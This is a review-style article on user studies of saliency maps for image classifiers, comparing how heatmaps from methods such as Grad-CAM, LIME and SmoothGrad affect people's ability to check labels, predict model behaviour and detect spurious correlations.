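Raees and Papangelis counted 15 studies that used a real AI and seven that used a simulated one. With a simulated AI, researchers decide which recommendations are wrong and what the display highlights, so they can test one factor at a time. But the errors they invent may be easier or harder to notice than those of a real network. Müller excluded studies with simulated systems because people find it hard to imitate a network's output. This may have left out some of the better-designed studies, since researchers trained in running experiments often use simulations.

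### What 68 studies of saliency maps found

Müller's review covers 68 studies in 52 publications from 2016 to early 2024. It includes only studies that used maps from a real neural network and measured how well people performed a task, so it leaves out those in which people only reported whether they liked or trusted the maps.

At least 62% of the studies tested lay people, and another 16% did not describe their participants but probably used lay people too. About 7% tested people with a technical background, 9% tested experts in the subject of the images and 6% tested AI experts. Most of the studies used everyday photographs from general collections such as ImageNet. The most common networks were versions of ResNet (43% of studies) and VGG (21%). The most common methods for producing the maps were Grad-CAM (57%), SmoothGrad (21%), Integrated Gradients (15%) and LIME (10%).

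Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition that had no explanation:

| Result reported at least once | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results. If a map helps people when the AI is right, harms them when the AI is wrong and does not change how long they take, the study counts in all three rows. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, since they show only that a result occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was. Only 53% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed, so some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance.

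The kind of task mattered more than the method that produced the map. In model-focused tasks, maps often helped, mostly when the AI was wrong. They helped most consistently when people were looking for a fault, such as a classifier's reliance on the background instead of the object. When the AI was right, maps generally made no difference or did harm. They also did not explain why a network confused two similar classes, such as two species of fox, probably because the map highlights much the same parts of the animal whichever species the network chooses.

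In decision tasks, benefits were rarer and appeared mostly when the AI was right. The few positive results for simple image classification came from studies that compared people using maps against random guessing, or real maps against random highlights, and both baselines are easy to beat. Müller explains the pattern by what a map has to do in each kind of task. In a model-focused task, it has to help people notice that the AI is doing something wrong, while in a decision task it has to direct them to the right part of the image.

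There is less evidence for the pattern in decision tasks than in model-focused ones, and it comes mainly from one medical study and a few studies in which maps taught people to distinguish similar categories. The pattern would also appear if maps only made people agree with the AI more often, as heatmap A does. Müller lists five studies in which maps increased agreement without making people more accurate.

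The quality of the maps had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. Even badly distorted maps usually did not make it worse, which suggests that people were not getting much useful information from the accurate ones. Müller thinks many of the tasks were unsuitable because the difficulty was not in knowing where to look. To estimate someone's age from a photograph, for instance, people already know to look at the face, but they have to work out the age from the wrinkles.

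### Automatic scores and legibility tests

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often score maps by computer instead. A deletion score measures how fast the network's output falls as software blacks out the highest-scoring pixels. An insertion score measures how fast the output rises as software restores those pixels to a blurred copy of the image. A localisation score measures how much of the highlighting falls within a box a person has drawn around the object.

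In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared seven automatic scores with the performance of 166 people, nearly all of them graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three images of one kind of object, such as an ostrich, each with a map. They then estimated how often the network classified such images correctly and predicted which of six further images it would get right.

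| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about further images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which the method was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

People estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either other method. On the further images, only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was statistically significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so asking people for their opinion of the maps would not have shown which were more useful.

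Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores overall, although it is one of the methods that failed the original sanity checks. Better automatic scores sometimes went with worse estimates from people, as insertion scores did, for example, among people who saw LIME maps. The deletion and localisation scores were the only ones whose significant relationships with people's estimates were all in the expected direction.

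Kares and colleagues showed that automatic scores can rank methods differently from an experiment with people. Müller reports similar mismatches in other studies, both for scores that measure faithfulness to the network and for scores that measure similarity to the areas people consider important. The experiment by Kares and colleagues did not include a decision task, and it had no group without maps, so it does not show that any of the three methods helped.

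Such mismatches arise because deletion and insertion scores measure how a map relates to a network, while a decision also depends on what a person infers from the map. If the map highlights the same patch of lung whether the network is right or wrong about pneumonia, it could get excellent scores in both cases without helping a doctor catch the error.

Developers of new methods often include people in their tests, but those tests may only check whether people can read the maps. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) developed a way to stop maps from highlighting objects that do not match a text prompt. They showed 200 participants heatmaps of images that contained at least two objects and asked which object the model was focusing on, with "None of them" as an option. People answered more accurately and more confidently when the maps used the new method.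 The new maps were therefore easier to read, but participants received no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so the test could not show whether the maps would help anyone make a decision.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, tested a method that assigns Shapley values to shapes in the image instead of pixels or patches. Their 43 participants saw a heatmap and a version of the image that revealed only a highlighted area, then chose the object from a list. MorphoSHAP was no better than Grad-CAM at helping them recognise the object: they were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. But when they saw the full image with all the heatmaps side by side, they preferred MorphoSHAP's in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%.

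If people can recognise an object from the highlighted area, that area contains enough of the object to identify it. In a decision task, however, the person can already see the whole image and needs to know whether the AI's answer is right. Maps that are easy to read could even lead to worse decisions. Müller cites one experiment in which well-placed, interpretable maps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

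## Lay people checking image labels with heatmaps

Some of the early optimism about heatmaps came from two tests in the Grad-CAM paper. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one of the two, and asked 43 online workers which object it depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, where random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

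In the other test, 54 workers saw visualisations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so workers could not judge reliability from the labels. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

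Both tests compared one kind of map with another. No participant worked without a map, and the reliability test included no wrong labels, the cases where users most need help. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a refined version of Grad-CAM, made a similar comparison. Its 13 participants knew the correct class of each photograph and chose the map that better described the object. They preferred the new map for about 44% of the 250 photographs and the Grad-CAM map for 22%, and the paper presented this as evidence of greater trust in the network.

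### Accepting or rejecting a label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included the missing comparison. Its 320 lay participants each judged whether a network's labels for 30 photographs were right. Half saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half saw dogs of 120 breeds. Before each decision, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three sample photographs of that class.

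The control group saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. Four other groups also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the image that most raise the network's score for the label
- a placebo map from software that finds the most eye-catching object without consulting the network
- the three training photographs with the same label that the network treated as most similar to the one in question

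A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning they had small alterations designed to make the network fail. The table covers the other two thirds, half of which had wrong labels.

| Shown with the photograph | Objects: right labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
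| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Placebo map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Neither map computed from the network helped people reject wrong labels. With Grad-CAM, people accepted slightly more labels, both right and wrong. On dog images, the share of right labels they accepted was 17 percentage points higher than the share of wrong ones, the same gap as in the control group. With Extremal Perturbation, the gap fell to about 12 points.

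Over all the photographs, including the adversarial ones, accuracy on objects was 72.4% in the control group, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with nearest examples. Nearest examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dogs, the control group scored 61.7%, and the groups with Extremal Perturbation and nearest examples did significantly worse, at about 57%. On adversarial photographs of dogs, heatmaps and examples both tended to make people agree with the network's mistake.

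Heatmaps did best in the study when Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in ImageNet, where the network is right about 73% of the time. They estimated an accuracy of 88.8% for people with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 84.8% for the control group, which saw no heatmaps. The AI alone would score 80.8% under an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the network's confidence was high enough.

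However, most of Grad-CAM's advantage over the control group came from easy photographs with correct labels. People accepted 92% of these labels without a map, 98% with Grad-CAM and 96% with the placebo. The placebo did almost as well, so much of the benefit probably came from having the object pointed out, or from being more willing to accept labels.

The same weighting gave a worse result for dogs. The automatic rule scored 81.1%, and neither the control group nor any group with heatmaps matched it. People shown nearest examples scored 82.9%, even though they were worse than the control group at rejecting wrong labels. The network is usually right about dogs, so accepting more of its labels raises accuracy.

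In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) also found that people tended to believe wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In the agreement task, workers saw a photograph and an explanation of the network's prediction, then judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, workers believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

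Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that workers could not rely on what they already knew. An advice-only group would have seen neither a name nor an explanation and had nothing to judge, so the study compares people with random guessing instead. It measures how much people can tell from the map alone, though in practice they would know more.

### The same object, whether the label is right or wrong

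For one photograph in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet. The Grad-CAM map highlights the bird, as a map for the correct label probably would. The researchers noticed that heatmaps often just marked the main object, whether or not the label was correct. The nearest examples were more informative in this case because they showed lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack.

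The results from HIVE show how little people learn from a map like this. Suppose a network is right about 80% of birds, and people find its maps convincing at the rates Kim and colleagues measured. If someone finds a map convincing, the probability that the prediction is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.724}{0.8 \times 0.724 + 0.2 \times 0.672} \approx 0.81$$

If the person finds the map unconvincing, the same calculation gives a 0.77 probability that the prediction is right. The prediction is likely to be right in both cases, so the person should accept it, and looking at the map doesn't change that decision. With the ImageNet figures, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.72. The difference is larger, but it still gives no reason to reject a prediction.

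Kim and colleagues also showed people four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and asked which class was correct. People chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, but 26.4% of the time when it had not, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they were right for 53.6% of the misidentified birds. The maps therefore gave people some help in recognising the network's prediction but almost none in correcting its mistakes.

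BagNet provides the clearest evidence that the maps look alike. This network makes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total, so people only had to pick the reddest of the four maps to find its prediction. They picked the right map for 50.4% of the birds that BagNet identified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps for the leading classes look similar to people.

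*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine-grained scales, which it considers unreliable. The paper is mainly about explanations that match parts of an image to stored examples. Its criticism applies less to the four-map task, in which people choose an answer.

The location of the highlighting on a heatmap cannot settle a choice between two names for the same bird. The first Grad-CAM test avoided this problem because its photographs contained two different objects. When a dog and a cat are both in the picture, the maps for "dog" and "cat" highlight different places. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes a related difficulty. Maps can be used to answer different questions, for example about one specific class or a broader group of classes, and users may misread which question a map is meant to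 answer. Someone checking the label "lorikeet" wants to know why the network chose it over "bee eater", but an ordinary Grad-CAM map shows only which areas supported "lorikeet".

To be useful for checking a dog's breed, a map would have to pick out a feature that distinguishes that breed from others. The maps in the study by Nguyen and colleagues usually covered a rough area of the body. Even a precise map of the ears would help only someone who knew what that breed's ears should look like.

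### Bad maps and uncertain predictions

If people checked the network's reasons, as the early proponents hoped, obviously bad maps should make them more sceptical. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 online workers who guessed people's ages from photographs. Every group given AI advice saw the same network's estimates, so only the explanations differed. The good maps came from that network and mostly highlighted areas around the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose. One set of bad maps came from a network trained to rely partly on the background, and another was random blobs near the edge of the picture.

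| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person without AI | 10.0 |
| AI alone | 8.5 |
| Person with the AI's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and sound map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and map from the background-trained network | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the AI's estimate reduced errors, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so the sound maps may still have had a smaller benefit. If they did, the much simpler change of introducing the AI as a teammate called Pat, with a picture and no maps, worked just as well, as that group's average error was also 8.0 years.

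Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the AI's estimates, and the poor maps did not significantly reduce it either. People rated the sound maps 5.4 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.7. Some participants noticed the problem. One remarked that the AI had recognised the face badly, but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

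Ignoring the bad maps did no harm, because the estimates were equally good in every group. But the participants did not know this, and the maps made no significant difference to their trust even when the estimate was poor. They would probably also have ignored a bad map from a bad network.

People in the HIVE studies valued explanations even though they gained little from them. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for study, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

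People might still sense from an explanation that the AI is unsure. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) studied this with handwritten digits in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*. Each of the 659 participants classified one digit, given the AI's answer and either no explanation, three similar examples, a Grad-CAM map or a written reason. The network was uncertain about half of the digits in the pool, and half of its answers were wrong.

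Across the three groups with explanations, people said the AI was very confident on 84% of the digits it was sure about and 78% of those it was unsure about. The explanations did little to reveal the AI's uncertainty, which a confidence score would have shown directly. Because these figures combine the three groups, they don't isolate the effect of Grad-CAM.

Cau and colleagues found that similar examples were the most persuasive explanation, even when the AI was wrong, while the effects of Grad-CAM varied with how uncertain the AI was. Similar examples are therefore not a dependable replacement for heatmaps. They helped Nguyen's participants with everyday objects, but they increased overreliance with dog images and in Cau's study. People can use a similar example to catch a mistake only if they can see how it differs from the image they are judging.

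Participants in all three groups ranked the digit itself as the most useful thing on the screen. When the AI was right, they ranked its answer second and the explanation third, and when it was wrong, they reversed the two. People may have turned to the explanation when the answer looked odd, but the rankings do not show that they learned anything from it.

### Whether the tasks were too easy

Müller, Thoß and colleagues argue in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that naming an object in plain view is a poor test of heatmaps, because someone who recognises a bee eater does not need a map to find it. They instead showed 24 participants only the 5% of an image that mattered most according to Grad-CAM, another attribution method (XRAI), or other people, and asked whether the visible part matched a label.

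With indoor scenes, people responded to Grad-CAM's selections about as fast as to areas other people had chosen, in just under a second. XRAI's selections took them about a quarter of a second longer. With objects such as lighthouses, they responded more slowly to both methods' selections than to the human ones. How well an attribution finds the informative part of an image therefore depends on the method and the kind of image, although people checking a label can normally see the whole image.

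The results for dogs are a better test of the reply because they left plenty of room for improvement. On ordinary dog photographs, half of them with wrong labels, the control group was right 58.3% of the time and the Grad-CAM group 58.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the photographs by difficulty:

| Dog photographs | Label and confidence only | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the network's confidence was a good guide | 77.0% | 76.7% |
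| Medium: the network was about 50% confident | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| Hard: the network's confidence was misleading | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Grad-CAM may have helped a little when the network was unsure, but people did worse with it on the hard photographs, where they had the most to gain. These subgroups are small, so the differences could be due to chance. Even the everyday objects left room for improvement, since the control group accepted 39% of the wrong labels. In the age-guessing task, errors averaged eight years or more in every group.

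Lack of knowledge is a more likely explanation for the dog results, but the evidence for it is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues asked people before each trial whether they knew the breed. People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right on 60.8% of the breeds they said they knew and 60.3% of the others. Perhaps people can recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from a close relative.

Knowing how heatmaps work did not seem to help. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet photographs with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0% on average, and the six who used nearest examples scored 76.7%. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the researchers with Grad-CAM did not clearly outperform the lay participants.

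### Named features and newer models

A display might be more useful to beginners if it named the features to look for. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested networks that first detect named features, such as a striped chest, and then base their prediction only on those. In one of their studies, 342 people each sorted ten photographs of two sparrow species, and the AI was right about eight of the ten.

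| Support | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| AI's label | 79% |
| Label and list of features | 82% |
| Label and features that people could correct | 83% |

Both groups that saw features did significantly better than people without AI, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the label. The clearest gains came on photographs the AI had classified correctly, so most of the improvement did not come from catching the AI's errors.

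In the last group, correcting a feature also updated the AI's prediction. About a third of this group never corrected anything. Without them, the group's score rises to 86%, which is significantly better than with the label alone, though only just (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to make corrections may have been more motivated. They doubt that this fully explains the improvement, because leaving out the equivalent people in a similar study of fraudulent emails did not improve the results.

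People can use a display of named features without knowing anything about sparrows. If it lists a striped chest as absent and the photograph shows stripes, they can see the mistake, whereas a patch of colour over the chest doesn't give them a specific claim to check. The email study used vaguer features, such as "time pressure". Both groups that saw them scored 83%, against 81% with the label alone, and the difference was not significant. Neither study tested heatmaps, so they do not show directly that named features work better.

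Heatmaps may still help people who already have named features to work with. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could inspect and correct features reached 75% accuracy, and those who also had saliency maps reached 81.7%. The paper presents this as a sign that the maps help, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and experts can judge what a map highlights better than lay people can.

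Recent studies of vision-language models, which process both images and text, have mostly not tested whether heatmaps help people check a model's labels. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the parts of seven artworks they thought relevant to a term such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked maps from seven attribution methods. This measures how well the maps match human expectations, but participants did not judge whether the model was right. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people judged whether a model's answers were correct, but they used written explanations and could not see the image.

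The experiments in which lay people accepted or rejected labels with heatmaps used much weaker models than those now available. The network in the study by Nguyen and colleagues mislabeled more than a quarter of ImageNet photographs. A better model would give people fewer mistakes to catch, and if it mainly confused closely related categories, the heatmaps for right and wrong labels would be even harder to tell apart.

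## Using heatmaps to predict a model's answers and find its faults

Someone checking a label can ignore the heatmap and look at the picture. In model-focused tasks, people predict the model's answer or judge whether the model is fit to use, so the picture alone is not enough. Heatmaps should be more likely to help with these tasks because they describe the model.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence comes from the LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

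The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the same questions again.

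| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had suspected the snow before seeing any explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Still, the explanations are probably the main reason 13 more students mentioned the snow. The conditions were favourable, though, because the fault affected every prediction, snow is easy to see, and the students already knew about spurious features.

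### Predicting what a network will recognise

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a network with no planted fault. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, and earned 50p for every correct prediction. For each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs to learn how the network behaved. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three.

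Half of the participants saw heatmaps beside these examples. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels by fixed rules. No participant saw a heatmap of the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the heatmap could not reveal the answer.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, although participants had no way of knowing that.

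People found the network's mistakes harder to predict than its correct detections. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their study design does not support firm conclusions about each kind of mistake.

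The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map could highlight, such as the animal's legs or outline, compared with 55% among people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. Focusing on features a map can highlight could be a disadvantage if the network is responding to the contrast or lighting of the whole image. Maps also show very little when the network misses an animal, because they have hardly any evidence for the label to display.

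Predictions of this kind were still difficult for people with maps in the 2025 experiment by Kares and colleagues.

### Guessing the wrong label

Maps can also make predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers a photograph with its correct label and told them an algorithm had misidentified it. The workers then had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. Some also saw five maps of the photograph, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and three settings of Extremal Perturbation.

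In the first experiment, workers picked the right option 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. The two conditions used different photographs, and many workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore repeated the experiment with separate groups of workers and the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, and the gap was slightly larger.

| Probable cause of the mistake | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
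|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The network named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The network inferred an object from the setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The dataset's own label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |
| All photographs | 200 | 63% | 73% |

The overall difference and the differences for lookalikes and settings were significant, but the small gains in the second and third rows were not.

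The four false options were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network's answer was often the only one that resembled the photograph, and people could find it just by looking. The five maps, one of which blacked out 80% of the image, may have distracted them from the resemblance. Shen and Huang offer other possible explanations, including that attribution methods work poorly in the same cases where the classifier fails. They showed all the maps together, so a single map might still have helped.

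Maps did harm when the network had relied on the setting, even though they had revealed this kind of reliance in the husky test. The two tasks were different. Students in the husky test saw ten predictions from a classifier with one rule and two possible answers, while Shen and Huang's workers had to name a specific wrong answer. In one of Shen and Huang's examples, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain", though there may not have been a curtain in it. A map that highlights the bathroom does not show which bathroom object the network's label refers to.

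### Snow, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested when people can learn a network's rule from maps and apply it to new images. They recruited 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. The usefulness of the maps after $K$ training images is

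$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same images without them. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so people have to predict the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

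The three pairs of categories were huskies and wolves, leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, and kit foxes and red foxes. The classifier for huskies and wolves again relied on the background, and a standard ImageNet network often confused the two kinds of fox. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the model's answers that people saw were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. The table gives each method's score over all three sessions, and † marks scores significantly better than the score for studying without maps.

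| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo (eye-catching areas) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradients multiplied by pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn) | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |

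With huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers in the last session, against 62.9% for people without maps. This is much better evidence than the original husky test because the experiment had separate groups, a placebo and a measure of how well people could apply what they had learned. The gains were smaller with leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

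Colin and colleagues looked for the reason. In the fox images, unlike in the other two datasets, the areas highlighted for one species looked very much like the areas highlighted for the other, and the more alike these areas were, the less the maps helped. The fox maps did not seem to be less faithful, judging by deletion scores, and across the three datasets the more faithful methods were if anything slightly less useful. The fox maps were also not noticeably more complex, judging by how well software could compress them.

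This makes sense because a map only shows which parts of an image mattered to the network. If it highlights the ground beneath a wolf, a person can see that the ground is white there but not beneath the huskies. If it highlights a fox's ears, which both species have, the network could be responding to their width, their tips or the fur inside them. Leaves are in between, perhaps because people can see differences in the veins and edges once they know to look there.

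The comparison covers only three pairs of categories, and the foxes were unusual in another way. Colin and colleagues chose them because the network made so many mistakes on them, and the network may not have followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 images. Similarity is the most convincing explanation so far, but no experiment has tested it against the possibility that there was no simple rule to learn.

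### Recommending a faulty model

People who buy or release a model have to decide whether to use it at all. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of dogs with a network's labels and maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready to sell. More than 80% of participants reported some experience with machine learning.

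One faulty network had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. These are the average ratings for that network and a sound one:

| | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Network trained on telltale backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

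With two of the methods, people rated the faulty network clearly lower than the sound one, although some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. For all three methods, most people said the faulty network's maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Many had therefore noticed something odd but were not sure it mattered.

Participants rejected the other faulty networks much more firmly. One had learned from random labels, another had random weights in its last layer, and in a third case the network had to label breeds it had never seen. The median rating for the network with random labels was 1 or 2, depending on the type of map. But participants said they rejected these networks because the predicted labels were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may be specific to tasks like naming dog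 breeds, where people can judge the labels for themselves.

Maps might not have been much use for finding bad training labels anyway. In a test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds and dogs, 10% of which they had mislabeled. Its maps for the mislabeled images looked very similar to those from a network trained with the right labels. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird can still base that answer on the part of the image that shows the dog.

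### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps people find a model's faults to know what to look for. They told only one of two groups that the network might rely on spurious features. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. They saw the predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores for how strongly the network relied on named concepts.

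| Median rating | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The median rating of the faulty network was 3 with maps and 4 without, so the maps helped somewhat, and the effect was significant among people who had no warning. But 3 is the neutral midpoint of the scale, which gives little reason to stop a release. Only people with both a warning and concept scores rated the faulty network unfavorably, and concept scores require someone to think of the suspicious concept first.

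Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps themselves, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as images of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. When an image contained the tag or the stripes, maps from the faulty network generally highlighted them. Maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it. A developer who inspects only images without the tag could also miss that fault, because the maps have no tag to highlight.

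*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations on this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Such a score can show that explanations of sound and faulty networks differ, but a developer still has to notice the difference, usually without a sound network for comparison.

### False alarms

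A map can also highlight something the network does not use. Adebayo and colleagues gave a sound network and the faulty one images with the hospital tag added, then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means that the two maps are identical, and the sound network should score much lower than the faulty one.

| Images | Plain gradients: faulty network | Plain gradients: sound network | SmoothGrad: faulty network | SmoothGrad: sound network |
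|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, and with plain gradients on dogs, the network without the fault scored higher. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps would have little reason to conclude that the network relied on it.

An earlier experiment suggests that people do draw the wrong conclusion. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes networks that learned to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from photographs with a caption written across them. In one version the caption always named the object, and in another it was a random word. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each had relied on the picture. For cabs, they had all relied mainly on it.

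Fifty online workers looked at sets of four images with maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For images of cabs, workers thought the caption mattered more to the network whose captions were always correct, and saw no clear difference for the other network. They reported high confidence roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map gave the right impression, the other did not.

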